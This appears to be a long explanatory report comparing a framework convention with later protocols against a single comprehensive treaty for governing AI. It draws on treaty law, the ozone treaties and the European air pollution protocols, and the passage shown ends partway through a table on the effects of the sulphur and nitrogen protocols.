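# A framework convention with later protocols, or one comprehensive treaty, for AI

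## The two ways to build a treaty regime

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it to common rules. International law has no parliament to impose such rules, so each state decides for itself whether to join. For large subjects, governments have mostly taken one of two approaches. The first is a framework convention, a general treaty that sets aims, broad duties and institutions, with specific rules added later in separate treaties called protocols. Ozone, climate change and tobacco control have treaties of this kind. The second is one comprehensive treaty that contains the detailed rules from the start, as for the law of the sea and chemical weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same choice. The Council of Europe, a regional human rights organisation, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and Singapore called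 in 2026 for a UN convention on the subject.

### How a treaty comes to bind

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out rules for treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". Conventions, protocols, covenants and pacts are therefore all treaties, and none is more binding because of its name.

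States first negotiate the text, either at a diplomatic conference convened for the purpose or within an existing international organisation. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, explains that negotiators on environmental subjects work mostly by consensus, so a text goes through unless a state objects, and silence counts as agreement. Delegates put contested passages in brackets and remove the brackets as states drop their objections. Adoption then fixes the wording. At a conference, adoption requires a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*.

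At this point the treaty binds nobody, and signature usually does not change that. A state that signs subject to ratification takes on no positive duties, but it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012). A state consents to the obligations by ratifying the treaty, which its government does by depositing a formal document with the treaty's custodian, often the UN Secretary-General. A vote in the national parliament is not enough if the government never deposits the document. The gap between signature and ratification gives a state time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, and there is generally no deadline. States that did not sign can usually accede, which has the same effect in a single step.

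Even a state that has ratified must wait for the treaty to enter into force. The treaty normally sets the condition, and conditions differ a good deal. The statute of the International Criminal Court required 60 ratifications and then a further wait of two to three months. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by every state on a list in one of its annexes, so a single listed state can hold the whole treaty back by doing nothing. Only when the treaty is in force for a state is that state a party. (Bodies such as the European Union can be parties too, where the treaty allows it.)

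Two devices make this sequence more flexible. Some treaties let states apply them provisionally before entry into force, and a state can normally stop doing so at any time. Many also permit reservations, which are statements by which a state excludes or alters particular provisions for itself. Provisional application puts the rules into practice sooner and reservations help bring in more states, but both make the rules somewhat less firm.

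### The framework convention and its protocols

Framework conventions are a fairly recent technique and have no legal definition. *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool* (Matz-Lück, 2009) describes them by their common features. The convention contains the objectives, broad commitments and a general system of governance, and the parties leave detailed rules and specific targets to other agreements, which they may conclude at the same time or later. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024), a study of a possible framework convention on AI, draws on this account and distinguishes three kinds of clause.

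A framework convention contains three kinds of provisions. The first sets objectives for the convention and for everything later developed under it. The second gives the parties general duties to take "measures" or "steps", or to develop policies and strategies, towards those objectives. These duties are vague, but they are legally binding from the day the convention enters into force. The 1992 climate convention, for instance, requires governments to compile inventories of their greenhouse gases and draw up national strategies. The third creates the institutions that keep the process going, typically a secretariat for administration and a conference of the parties, where all parties meet regularly to review the treaty and prepare or adopt further rules.

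Villalobos and Maas point out that none of these clauses is unique to framework conventions. A comprehensive treaty also has objectives, and often a conference of the parties. A framework convention differs in that its drafters agree that a problem exists and on who will deal with it, but deliberately postpone deciding exactly what each state must do.

Leaving specific rules to later protocols changes how states bargain over them. By Gehring's account, the convention defines the problem in general terms and settles who may take part in the next round. Reluctant governments then have to keep attending talks, where they face the same demands from other states and new scientific findings that are awkward to dismiss. Talks on specific rules often begin before the convention has entered into force. States also have a reason to join, because joining gives them a seat at negotiations that would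 otherwise take place only among governments that had chosen one another.

The United Nations guide lists six uses of the word "protocol" in treaty practice, including protocols that amend an older treaty and optional protocols through which willing states accept additional obligations. Under a framework convention, a protocol is a separate treaty with specific obligations that carry out the convention's general aims, and states ratify it separately. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, is the usual example.

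Most protocols are open only to parties of the parent convention because they rely on its principles, institutions and decision-making procedures. This allows a protocol to be very short, but a state that ratified it alone would be accepting rules that depend on a treaty it had declined to join. Villalobos and Maas mention an exception, the implementing agreements of some framework conventions, which states outside the convention may join. A party to the convention, however, can usually refuse every protocol and keep its seat at the conference of the parties.

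Matz-Lück denied that using a framework convention with later protocols is inherently quicker and more flexible. Conventions and protocols both fall under the ordinary law of treaties, so each protocol has to go through the whole process again, from negotiation to entry into force. When a framework regime does move fast, much of its speed must come from something other than its legal form.

### Comprehensive treaties and separate narrow ones

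A comprehensive treaty is meant to regulate the whole subject by itself. Gehring borrows a term from economics and calls this a "complete contract", as opposed to an incomplete one, which deliberately leaves matters for later decision. If the parties create no standing body to fill gaps, the text has to be thorough enough that no further decisions are necessary. Gehring doubts that anyone can write such a text for a problem that keeps changing, because even elaborate rules cannot provide for every future development.

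A comprehensive treaty gives states more room to trade across issues than a narrower negotiation does, because a state can accept a loss on one issue in return for a gain on another. Negotiators call this a package deal when they treat nothing as agreed until everything is. It works best where states want different things. Gehring observes that interests in trade or the law of the sea often diverge in ways that make exchanges possible, whereas on most environmental problems all states have to do much the same thing (pollute less) to get much the same benefit, and adding issues mainly adds complexity. Packages also take time to negotiate, and Gehring treats the law of the sea negotiations as a warning that a very large one can become slow and cumbersome, with a real risk that it fails entirely.

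States can also forgo a single regime and conclude separate treaties, each on one issue and with no common parent treaty. For AI, this might mean one treaty on autonomous weapons and another, unconnected, that suspends development of certain advanced systems. Some authors call this the piecemeal approach. Gehring counted more than 200 separate environmental treaty systems and thought this fragmentation was arguably a strength, since states could fit each arrangement to its problem.

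The distinction between narrow and comprehensive treaties matters for reading the literature on AI. Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention, but they compare it mainly with the piecemeal approach, and only some of their arguments also favour it over a comprehensive treaty. For example, they fear that AI law will split into rival regimes, perhaps one among the United States and its allies on the safety of AI models and another, led by China, on sharing the benefits. Either a framework convention or a comprehensive treaty with the same members could hold the two together, so this is an argument for unity rather than for frameworks in particular.

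Their point that vague shared duties are easier to accept across a political divide applies even more strongly against a comprehensive treaty, because states would have to agree on the details of every issue at once rather than on those of a single issue. They also warn that one specific treaty could lock in the rules on AI for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend. How strongly that warning applies to a comprehensive treaty depends on the procedures for change that its drafters include.

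Villalobos and Maas write that some narrow treaties have firmer enforcement than most framework conventions, citing the duty to accept safeguards in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A comprehensive treaty wouldn't necessarily share this advantage, because states may accept intrusive checks on one well-defined danger but resist them across a whole field.

### A scale, and what titles are worth

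In practice, treaties fall on a scale between a pure framework and a complete code. The 1985 ozone convention is near the framework end. It set up institutions and some supporting duties but no limits on any chemical. Some conventions go a little further and require states to accept a minimum of substantive obligations to join. For example, a state that ratifies the 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons must accept at least two of its protocols at the same time.

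Hybrid conventions fall between the two models. States write detailed obligations where they agree and leave the rest for protocols. In the Basel Convention of 1989, on the movement of hazardous waste across borders, they regulated transport in detail but could not agree on who pays for damage. They adopted a protocol on liability in 1999. Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid for AI, so the "framework convention" they prefer already has some features of a comprehensive treaty.

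A treaty's title is a poor guide to its place on this scale. According to the United Nations guide, the title normally has no overriding legal effect. Smith (2020), in *A Framework Convention for the Protection of the Environment*, counts the European air pollution convention of 1979 and the ozone convention as frameworks, though neither has the word in its name. Smith's test is whether the treaty provides a "skeleton structure" on which conferences of the parties can build. The tobacco convention is called a framework but contains most of its rules itself.

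The term "framework convention" is also used more loosely. In a proposal for a treaty on business and human rights, Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Ritual of Treaties as Gestures* (2022) used a definition under which the details may be left to protocols "or to national legislation". Under that definition, a framework convention could do everything its drafters intended without a single protocol. The number of protocols is therefore not a reliable measure of success, which has to be judged by what states did.

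### How the rules change later

Parties to an existing regime can change its rules in four general ways, which differ mainly in whether each state must ratify again.

| Method | How the parties adopt it | Fresh ratification | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New protocol | Often by a majority of two thirds or three quarters | Yes | Only states that ratify it |
| Amendment of the main text | Often by the same majorities; with the consent of all parties if the treaty has no rule | Yes | Normally only states that ratify it |
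| Change to an annex | By the majority the treaty sets | Usually no | Usually all parties that do not object in time |
| Decision of the parties | Usually by consensus | No | In practice all parties, though its legal force may be doubtful |

An annex is a part of the treaty, usually technical, that the parties can often change by a simpler procedure. In the common version, which Gehring describes, the conference of the parties votes for a change, which then takes effect automatically, frequently after 90 days, for every party that has not objected. Silence counts as consent, so the inertia that slows ratification helps the new rule take effect. Under the 1992 Baltic Sea convention, however, one objection stops the change for every party. Under the 1946 whaling convention, an objection gives the other parties more time to object, so that no state has to accept a limit that a competitor has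 just refused.

The word "technical" can mislead, because annexes of this kind include lists of protected species and limits on whaling. Fights over these have been so bitter that, in Gehring's account, later treaties mostly confine the simple procedure to real technicalities. The Montreal Protocol went furthest in the other direction by letting a majority tighten existing limits even for states that voted against the change. As of 2007, Gehring knew of no environmental treaty that had copied this procedure.

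Decisions of the parties are quicker still, but their legal force is less certain. In 1994, for example, the parties to the Basel Convention decided by consensus to ban exports of hazardous waste from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to the rest of the world. Some parties then argued that a decision alone could not change their obligations. The parties adopted the ban again in 1995 as a formal amendment, which in August 2006 still lacked enough ratifications to enter into force.

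Because AI changes quickly, the most important methods are probably those that don't require a new round of ratifications. Comprehensive treaties and frameworks can both use these methods, provided the drafters create a conference of the parties and put the rules likely to become outdated in an annex. Gehring describes a trade-off in which the more detail states write into the original treaty, the less room they leave for later rule-making.

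### Four questions for every case

Regimes on subjects as different as whales, waste and weapons are hard to compare directly. Asking the same four questions about each regime shows the differences that matter for AI.

A framework convention can be in force for many years with only general duties in it, so the date it entered into force does not show how long it took for a specific duty to bind anyone.

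A treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A precise obligation can be shallow if governments only wrote down what they were already doing, and a high rate of compliance may be a sign of this. A convention is an empty framework if its general duties never become specific and state behaviour hardly changes, however many parties it has.

A state can stay outside the convention, join it but refuse the protocols, or ratify with reservations. The number of parties alone is a poor measure of participation, because a regime may include nearly every country in the world but lack the two or three whose conduct causes the problem.

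In comparing how the rules were updated, it matters which of the four methods the parties used, whether states had to ratify again, and whether the problem had changed between the start of negotiations and the arrival of the new rule.

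## The ozone treaties: a framework that was filled within three years

The ozone treaties are the standard example of a framework convention that worked. Governments adopted the convention in March 1985 and a protocol with binding cuts in September 1987, and they have tightened those cuts many times since. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, credits the two treaties together with showing that multilateral cooperation works, in its *Summary of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). It is less clear how much of the success came from adopting the convention first.

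### Vienna, 1985: agreement without controls

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Treaty negotiations opened in 1982 under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), and countries soon split over controls. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in most spray cans, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. Neither proposal would have required much change from the side making it, since the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and European producers had spare capacity.

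Neither side gave way, so on 22 March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer without any controls. The convention's *Article 2*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, sets general duties. Parties must take "appropriate measures" against harmful changes to the ozone layer, "in accordance with the means at their disposal and their capabilities". They must also cooperate on research, monitoring and the drafting of later rules. CFCs appear only in an annex on research, as one of many substances for scientists to study.

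In a resolution printed in UNEP's *Vienna Convention Final Act* (1985), the delegates asked UNEP to continue work on a CFC protocol and to call a conference to adopt it, if possible in 1987. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which soon became known as the ozone hole.

### Montreal, 1987: the first cuts

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, thirty months after the convention. The convention did not enter into force until 22 September 1988, so governments negotiated and adopted the protocol before the convention bound any of them. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989.

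The protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related gases used in fire extinguishers. Industrial countries had to hold their CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, cut them by 20 per cent from July 1993 and halve them from July 1998. They only had to freeze halons, from 1992. In the original text, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, the halving of CFCs applied automatically unless a two-thirds majority of governments voted otherwise.

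The limits applied to a country's production and, separately, to its consumption, which the protocol defines by a simple sum:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The limit applied to the total for a group of chemicals, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to ozone. A government could therefore choose the cheapest cuts within the group. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay the cuts by ten years.

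The first limit took effect a little over four years after Vienna and more than seven years after talks began. By then, parties were preparing stricter rules.

| Step | Adopted | In force | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | January 1989 | CFCs halved by 1998, halons frozen |
| London adjustments | June 1990 | March 1991 | Listed CFCs and halons phased out by 2000 |
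| London Amendment | June 1990 | August 1992 | More chemicals added, Multilateral Fund created |
| Copenhagen adjustments | November 1992 | September 1993 | CFC phase-out moved to 1996, halons to 1994 |
| Copenhagen Amendment | November 1992 | June 1994 | Methyl bromide and HCFCs added |
| Montreal Amendment | September 1997 | November 1999 | Licences required for trade in the chemicals |
| Beijing Amendment | December 1999 | February 2002 | Limits on HCFC production, one more chemical added |
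| Montreal adjustments | September 2007 | May 2008 | HCFC phase-out brought forward |
| Kigali Amendment | October 2016 | January 2019 | HFCs added |

The phase-out dates in the table apply to industrial countries. Industry adopted HCFCs (hydrochlorofluorocarbons) and HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons) to replace CFCs. HCFCs do less damage to ozone than CFCs, and HFCs do almost none, but many HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases.

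### How parties tighten a limit without ratifying again

The table contains both amendments, which states must ratify, and adjustments, which need no ratification. An adjustment changes the limits or dates for a chemical that the protocol already lists.

At least every four years, expert panels assess the ozone layer and the available substitutes, and a party can use their findings to propose an adjustment that sets a stricter limit. The secretariat must send the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that decides on it, according to the protocol text published by METI, Japan's industry ministry. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they may vote, and the proposal needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The UN, as custodian of the treaty, notifies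 all parties of the result, and six months later the new limit binds them all, including any that voted against it.

The London Amendment introduced the double majority. According to the Ozone Secretariat's text of the amendment, this replaced a rule that the countries in favour had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The old rule gave most weight to the industrial countries, which used most of the chemicals. Under the new rule, either the industrial or the developing countries can block a change.

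An adjustment can be very small. In 1995 the parties lowered a ceiling on HCFCs by replacing "three point one" with "two point eight" in one paragraph, as UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows. Most governments would struggle to find parliamentary time for a treaty that made only that change.

The parties seem never to have used the protocol's well-known voting rule. In July 2026 two countries wanted the same committee seat, and the Ozone Secretariat's draft report of the meeting includes a warning that a vote would mark the first failure to reach consensus in the protocol's forty years. The possibility of a vote may still have mattered, because a government that can be outvoted gains less by holding out, but nobody can tell how much it mattered with no votes on record.

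To add a chemical to the list, however, the parties have to use the amendment procedure in the Vienna Convention, and the amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The rules differ because a government that ratifies the protocol accepts in advance that limits on the listed chemicals may become stricter, but has not agreed to limits on any others.

At the London meeting, the parties used both procedures on the same day, which allows an unusually clean comparison. The adjustments were agreed on 29 June 1990 and entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment took about three times as long, entering into force in August 1992.

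The slow route took longest for HFCs. Parties negotiated for seven years before they agreed on the Kigali Amendment on 15 October 2016, when HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. It requires industrial countries to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, and developing countries by 80 or 85 per cent in the 2040s. By October 2026, ten years after adoption, 175 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The other 23 were not bound by its limits.

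### Trade restrictions and money

The drafters at Montreal used trade restrictions to make it expensive for a state to refuse the protocol. Article 4 required parties to ban imports of the listed chemicals from states outside the protocol, starting in 1990. The consolidated text in the Ozone Secretariat's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2000) also bans exports to those states from 1993. The parties later extended the import ban to products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party could avoid these restrictions by proving that it met the protocol's limits.

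Under these rules, a country that stayed outside the protocol risked losing suppliers if it imported CFCs, and customers if it made CFCs or refrigerators. The rules also removed much of the reason for a chemical company to move its plants to such a country. As more countries joined, the market left to the others shrank, which gave them a stronger reason to join.

Poorer countries mainly objected that richer ones had caused the damage and were now asking them to pay for costlier chemicals. Trade restrictions did little to answer this objection, and China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The London Amendment therefore created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay developing countries' extra costs of meeting their obligations. Donors promised $160 million for the first three years, and up to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in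 1991 and India in 1992.

The timing suggests that the money was decisive for China and India, but the trade measures may also have mattered. The import ban had been in force for only six months when the fund was agreed, and the export ban was approaching while the two countries were deciding whether to join. The bans and the fund probably worked best together, because the bans made it more expensive to stay out and the fund helped pay for joining. Every country eventually joined the protocol. The Kigali Amendment offers a partial test, because its trade ban doesn't start until 2033 and most parties have already ratified it, though they may have had the ban in mind.

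The fund remains important, though governments no longer give it as much as its experts advise. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that a technical panel estimated needs of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, including $335 million carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That is a little over half the panel's lowest figure. The smaller budget isn't simply a sign of waning support, since developing countries had left a significant part of the previous budget of nearly $1 billion unspent, as the Ozone Secretariat noted in July.

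### What happened to the ozone layer

By the secretariat's count, parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The atmosphere responds more slowly because CFCs remain in it for decades. Levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to the levels before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

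WMO and UNEP publish a full scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 edition projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere.

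The size of the ozone hole in any one year is weak evidence of whether the protocol is working. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979, which scientists attribute mainly to an unusually strong ring of winds that trapped cold air over Antarctica, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The steady fall in ozone-depleting chemicals is better evidence that the protocol is working.

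The limits still exempt chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, and some of these leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reported new research finding that these leaks, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Parties have also reported much less HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, than scientists find in the air. In November 2026 they responded by requesting more analysis and voluntary data sharing.

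The regime has also slowed global warming, because CFCs are greenhouse gases. The original measures may avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050, according to an Earth Negotiations Bulletin estimate quoted by its publisher, IISD. The secretariat expects the Kigali Amendment to avoid up to another 0.5°C by 2100. HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell the next year.

### Whether ozone is an exception

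These results show that the protocol changed what states did, but not that a convention had to come first. Several features of the ozone problem would have helped under almost any kind of treaty.

Few companies made CFCs, and most of the output came from the United States and Western Europe. The American firm DuPont produced about a quarter. Negotiators could therefore address most of the problem by persuading a few governments, each of which had few factories to check. This probably explains much of why the framework was filled so quickly. It explains less about the later rounds, when the parties also had to control refrigeration and farming in countries that had made few of the chemicals.

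The United States had strong reasons of its own to act. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal cuts would cost about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancers, even if no other country joined in. The United States therefore had little need of a treaty to persuade it, and the 1987 cuts may not have been very deep for it in the sense used here. But its interest in acting was almost as strong in 1985, when countries agreed no controls, and that interest does not explain why the Europeans changed their position.

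The argument from substitutes is weaker than it looks, because the prospect of regulation sped up their development. In 1987 companies could cheaply replace CFCs in spray cans, which made a 50 per cent cut realistic, but they had no substitutes ready to sell for many refrigerators or for cleaning electronics. Chemical firms had shelved much of their research on substitutes in the early 1980s and resumed it when regulation began to look likely.

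The ozone hole is the hardest rival explanation to assess. News of it came between the two treaties and raised public pressure. But scientists had not established its cause when delegates met in Montreal, and the negotiators based their cuts on models of gradual global loss rather than on the Antarctic hole. Research flights tied the hole to chlorine only that autumn. The discovery therefore better explains the phase-out agreed in 1990 than the halving agreed in 1987.

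In principle, governments could have written the Montreal Protocol as a free-standing treaty, without the Vienna Convention. The convention did not become binding until a year after governments adopted the protocol, so its legal force cannot have produced the protocol. The request for a protocol by 1987 was in a separate resolution, which the conference could have passed without a convention. The adjustment procedure, the trade restrictions and the fund, which did most to make the regime effective, all belong to the protocol.

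The convention did help by committing governments to common research and monitoring, so they argued in 1987 from a shared body of evidence. It also supplied the procedure for amendments, and its broad wording proved useful three decades later, when parties added HFCs to an ozone treaty even though HFCs don't deplete ozone. They justified this by pointing to the convention's general duty to protect health and the environment, including from changes in climate that affect the ozone layer.

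The framework's main benefit may have been that it let governments stop arguing in 1985 without giving up or settling for a poor rule. The controls proposed at the time were a ban on spray cans and a cap on factory capacity, both weaker than the cuts governments accepted thirty months later. If the treaty had needed controls from the start, it would probably have included one of these or gone unsigned. This supports working in two stages, but only if the second stage comes soon. The small number of producers and the American interest in a deal made that much more likely for ozone.

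## European air pollution and the Mediterranean: many protocols under one convention

European air pollution was harder to control than CFCs because it came from power stations, factories and vehicles in every country rather than from a few chemical companies. Governments adopted the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979 and have since added eight protocols, several of which took more than five years to enter into force. The Mediterranean states had already guarded against an empty framework in the Barcelona Convention of 1976, which a state can join only if it also joins at least one protocol.

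### Geneva, 1979: weak duties and shared measurements

In the 1960s scientists linked the acidification of lakes in Scandinavia to sulphur dioxide emitted in continental Europe, mainly from burning coal and oil. Studies between 1972 and 1977 confirmed that air pollutants could travel several thousand kilometres before doing damage, according to UNECE's *Updated Handbook for the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2015). UNECE is the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which also includes the United States and Canada. Thirty-two governments from both sides of the Cold War, along with the European Community, signed the convention in Geneva in November 1979. It entered into force in March 1983.

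The opening duties are very weak. Article 2 commits the parties to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and, "as far as possible", to reduce it gradually. Article 3 commits them to develop policies and strategies "without undue delay". Neither article contains a number or a deadline, and a footnote confirms that the convention has no rule on liability for damage. The text also doesn't provide explicitly for later protocols. Gehring's *International Environmental Regimes* attributes this to how precarious agreement was in 1979. The parties adopted protocols anyway, so the missing clause seems to have done little harm.

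Gehring considers EMEP, a shared monitoring programme, the foundation of the whole regime. Before it existed, a government could deny that cutting its emissions would help a lake in Norway or Sweden. Under EMEP, governments report their emissions, and modellers combine the figures with data on weather and atmospheric chemistry. The modellers publish annual tables that estimate how much of each country's pollution lands in every other country. The national figures varied greatly in quality, and experts had to estimate some of the missing ones. Even so, governments stopped seriously contesting the method, and negotiators could argue about what to do rather than where the sulphur came from.

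The first protocol, in 1984, dealt only with how to pay for this programme. The parties agreed on actual cuts the following year.

### From one percentage to targets based on damage

| Protocol | Adopted | In force | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMEP (Geneva) | September 1984 | January 1988 | Shared funding for monitoring |
| Sulphur (Helsinki) | July 1985 | September 1987 | 30 per cent cut from 1980 levels by 1993 |
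| Nitrogen oxides (Sofia) | October 1988 | February 1991 | Emissions back to 1987 levels by the end of 1994 |
| Volatile organic compounds (Geneva) | November 1991 | September 1997 | Choice of three targets, usually a 30 per cent cut by 1999 |
| Second sulphur protocol (Oslo) | June 1994 | August 1998 | A different limit for each country, based on damage to ecosystems |
| Persistent organic pollutants (Aarhus) | June 1998 | October 2003 | Bans and limits on long-lasting toxic chemicals |
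| Heavy metals (Aarhus) | June 1998 | December 2003 | Limits on cadmium, lead and mercury |
| Gothenburg | November 1999 | May 2005 | National limits on four pollutants at once |

The Helsinki Protocol required every party to cut its sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent. This target was easy to understand and check, but it did not reflect how much sulphur lakes and forests could tolerate or how costs differed between countries. The United Kingdom, Spain and Ireland refused to join. Britain's absence mattered a good deal, because its emissions were among those that Nordic governments blamed for their dying fish.

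For nitrogen oxides, which come from vehicles as well as power stations, governments agreed only to return to 1987 levels and to apply emission standards to major new sources. The next protocol covers volatile organic compounds, gases from solvents and fuels that react with nitrogen oxides to form ground-level ozone, which harms crops and people. It gave governments more flexibility. Most parties chose a 30 per cent cut from a base year they could pick between 1984 and 1990, but Bulgaria, Greece and Hungary chose only to keep their emissions at 1988 levels.

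With the Oslo Protocol of 1994, the parties began to work backwards from the damage. Scientists estimated how much acid each type of ecosystem could absorb without lasting harm, which they call its critical load. Modellers then looked for the cheapest set of national cuts that would bring pollution down to a chosen level everywhere. In simplified form, the calculation is:

minimise Σᵢ Cᵢ(Eᵢ), subject to Σᵢ tᵢⱼEᵢ ≤ Lⱼ for every place j

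Here Eᵢ is country i's emissions, Cᵢ(Eᵢ) is the cost of holding them to that level, tᵢⱼ is the share of them that lands on place j, taken from EMEP's work, and Lⱼ is the most that negotiators will allow to fall there. Two countries with equal emissions can therefore receive quite different targets, because one is upwind of sensitive lakes or can cut more cheaply. The United Kingdom, Spain and Ireland all ratified the Oslo Protocol, although they had refused the flat cut.

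At Gothenburg in 1999, the parties extended this method to sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, volatile organic compounds and ammonia, which comes mostly from farming. One reason to treat them together is that sulphur, nitrogen oxides and ammonia all contribute to acidification, so a country may be able to protect the same forest more cheaply by cutting one rather than another. In 2012 the parties revised the protocol, adding fine particles and new commitments for 2020 and after.

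The more refined protocols took longer to enter into force. Those of 1985 and 1988 took a little over two years each, and every later one took at least four. The 2012 revision took even longer. Two thirds of the protocol's parties had to accept it first, and it entered into force on 7 October 2019, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Amendment of the text and annexes II to IX to the Protocol*. That was less than three months before the first year covered by its targets.

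Some changes have been faster. The revised protocol has a quicker procedure for amending some technical annexes, which treats parties that do not object as having consented. The UN notified the parties of a change to one annex in July 2020 and announced its entry into force in September 2021. Norway had opted out of the quicker procedure and accepted the change separately.

Low participation is another weakness. The convention had 51 parties by 2015, but the Gothenburg Protocol has only 33, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*. Italy ratified it in December 2025, 26 years after signing. Poland signed in 2000 but has not ratified, and Russia, Ukraine and Turkey are outside the protocol altogether.

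### The current revision of the Gothenburg Protocol

In December 2023 the parties decided to revise the protocol again. They have eight main issues to settle, including new national targets, ammonia, black carbon (soot), whether to regulate methane, and how to make ratification easier for countries still outside the protocol. In December 2025 they agreed to base their calculations on halving the harm to health and ecosystems across the region between 2015 and 2040, as reported in AirClim's *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision*.

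The parties have not decided whether "halving" applies to the most sensitive ecosystems or to those of medium sensitivity. Choosing the most sensitive ones would require much larger cuts, particularly in ammonia. The parties also disagree about how binding the farming rules should be, and the United Kingdom argues for voluntary guidance. According to *Revision of the Gothenburg Protocol* (Spranger, 2026), a presentation by the chair of the negotiating group, the parties at the same meeting paused preparations for negotiating national targets so that governments could check the emission figures used in the models.

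The technical annexes are another obstacle. They set limits for particular kinds of factory, engine and fuel, and the EU believes their length and complexity deter countries from ratifying. In statements printed in the Council of the EU's *Convention on Long Range Transboundary Air Pollution (CLRTAP)* (2026), it proposes shorter annexes that cover only the main sources, with the detail moved to guidance documents. It still wants some annexes because it fears that national targets without them could be "toothless". Spranger mentions a possible compromise in which countries outside the protocol could accept either binding targets or binding annexes and treat the other as optional.

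The EU supports extending the talks to 2028. The parties are due to set a new timetable at their meeting on 7–10 December 2026. Ruyssenaars (2026), in *Updates from the Convention*, gives December 2028 as a possible end date. If ratification then took as long as it did for the 2012 revision, the new rules would enter into force in 2036, four years before the target date.

### Whether the early protocols cut emissions

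Emissions in the region have fallen and every party to the Helsinki Protocol met its target, but this is weak evidence that the protocols worked, because governments that already expected their emissions to fall had the least to lose by joining. According to UNECE, by 2015 sulphur dioxide was 70 per cent below its 1990 level, volatile organic compounds were down by 50 per cent and nitrogen oxides by 40 per cent.

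The political scientist Marc Levy argued in *European Acid Rain* (1993) that the sulphur protocol made a difference, mainly because it showed publicly which governments had made a commitment and which had not. Statistical studies have had trouble confirming this. Murdoch, Sandler and a colleague compared 25 European countries between 1980 and 1990 and found the sulphur protocol more effective than the one on nitrogen oxides. But Isaksen points out in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (2018) that they had no comparison group outside the protocols, so they could not show what would have happened without them.

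Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, tried to correct for the fact that countries choose whether to join. Using data on 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994, they found that those that ratified the Helsinki Protocol had cut their emissions significantly, but that the protocol itself had "no discernible effect". Two later studies with different samples and methods reached the same conclusion. The results for nitrogen oxides were more favourable. Bratberg and colleagues compared emissions before and after the Sofia Protocol in countries that had and had not ratified it, and found that they fell about 2.1 per cent a year faster in those that had.

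Isaksen challenged the negative findings on sulphur with better data and a different method. The data cover the whole world from 1970 to 2008, which made it possible to compare parties with countries far from Europe. For each party, Isaksen built an artificial twin, a weighted mix of countries outside the protocol whose past emissions had followed nearly the same path. The estimated effect in year t is the gap between the two:

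effect(t) = party's emissions(t) − Σⱼ wⱼ × emissions of country j(t)

The weights wⱼ add up to one, and emissions per person are indexed to 100 in the year before the effect could begin. Isaksen left out Germany and the former Soviet countries because political upheaval had changed emissions there.

| Protocol | Year from which Isaksen counts | Gap after five years | Gap after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
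| Sulphur (Helsinki) | 1980 | −23% | −22% |
| Nitrogen oxides (Sofia) | 1987 | −11% | −18% |
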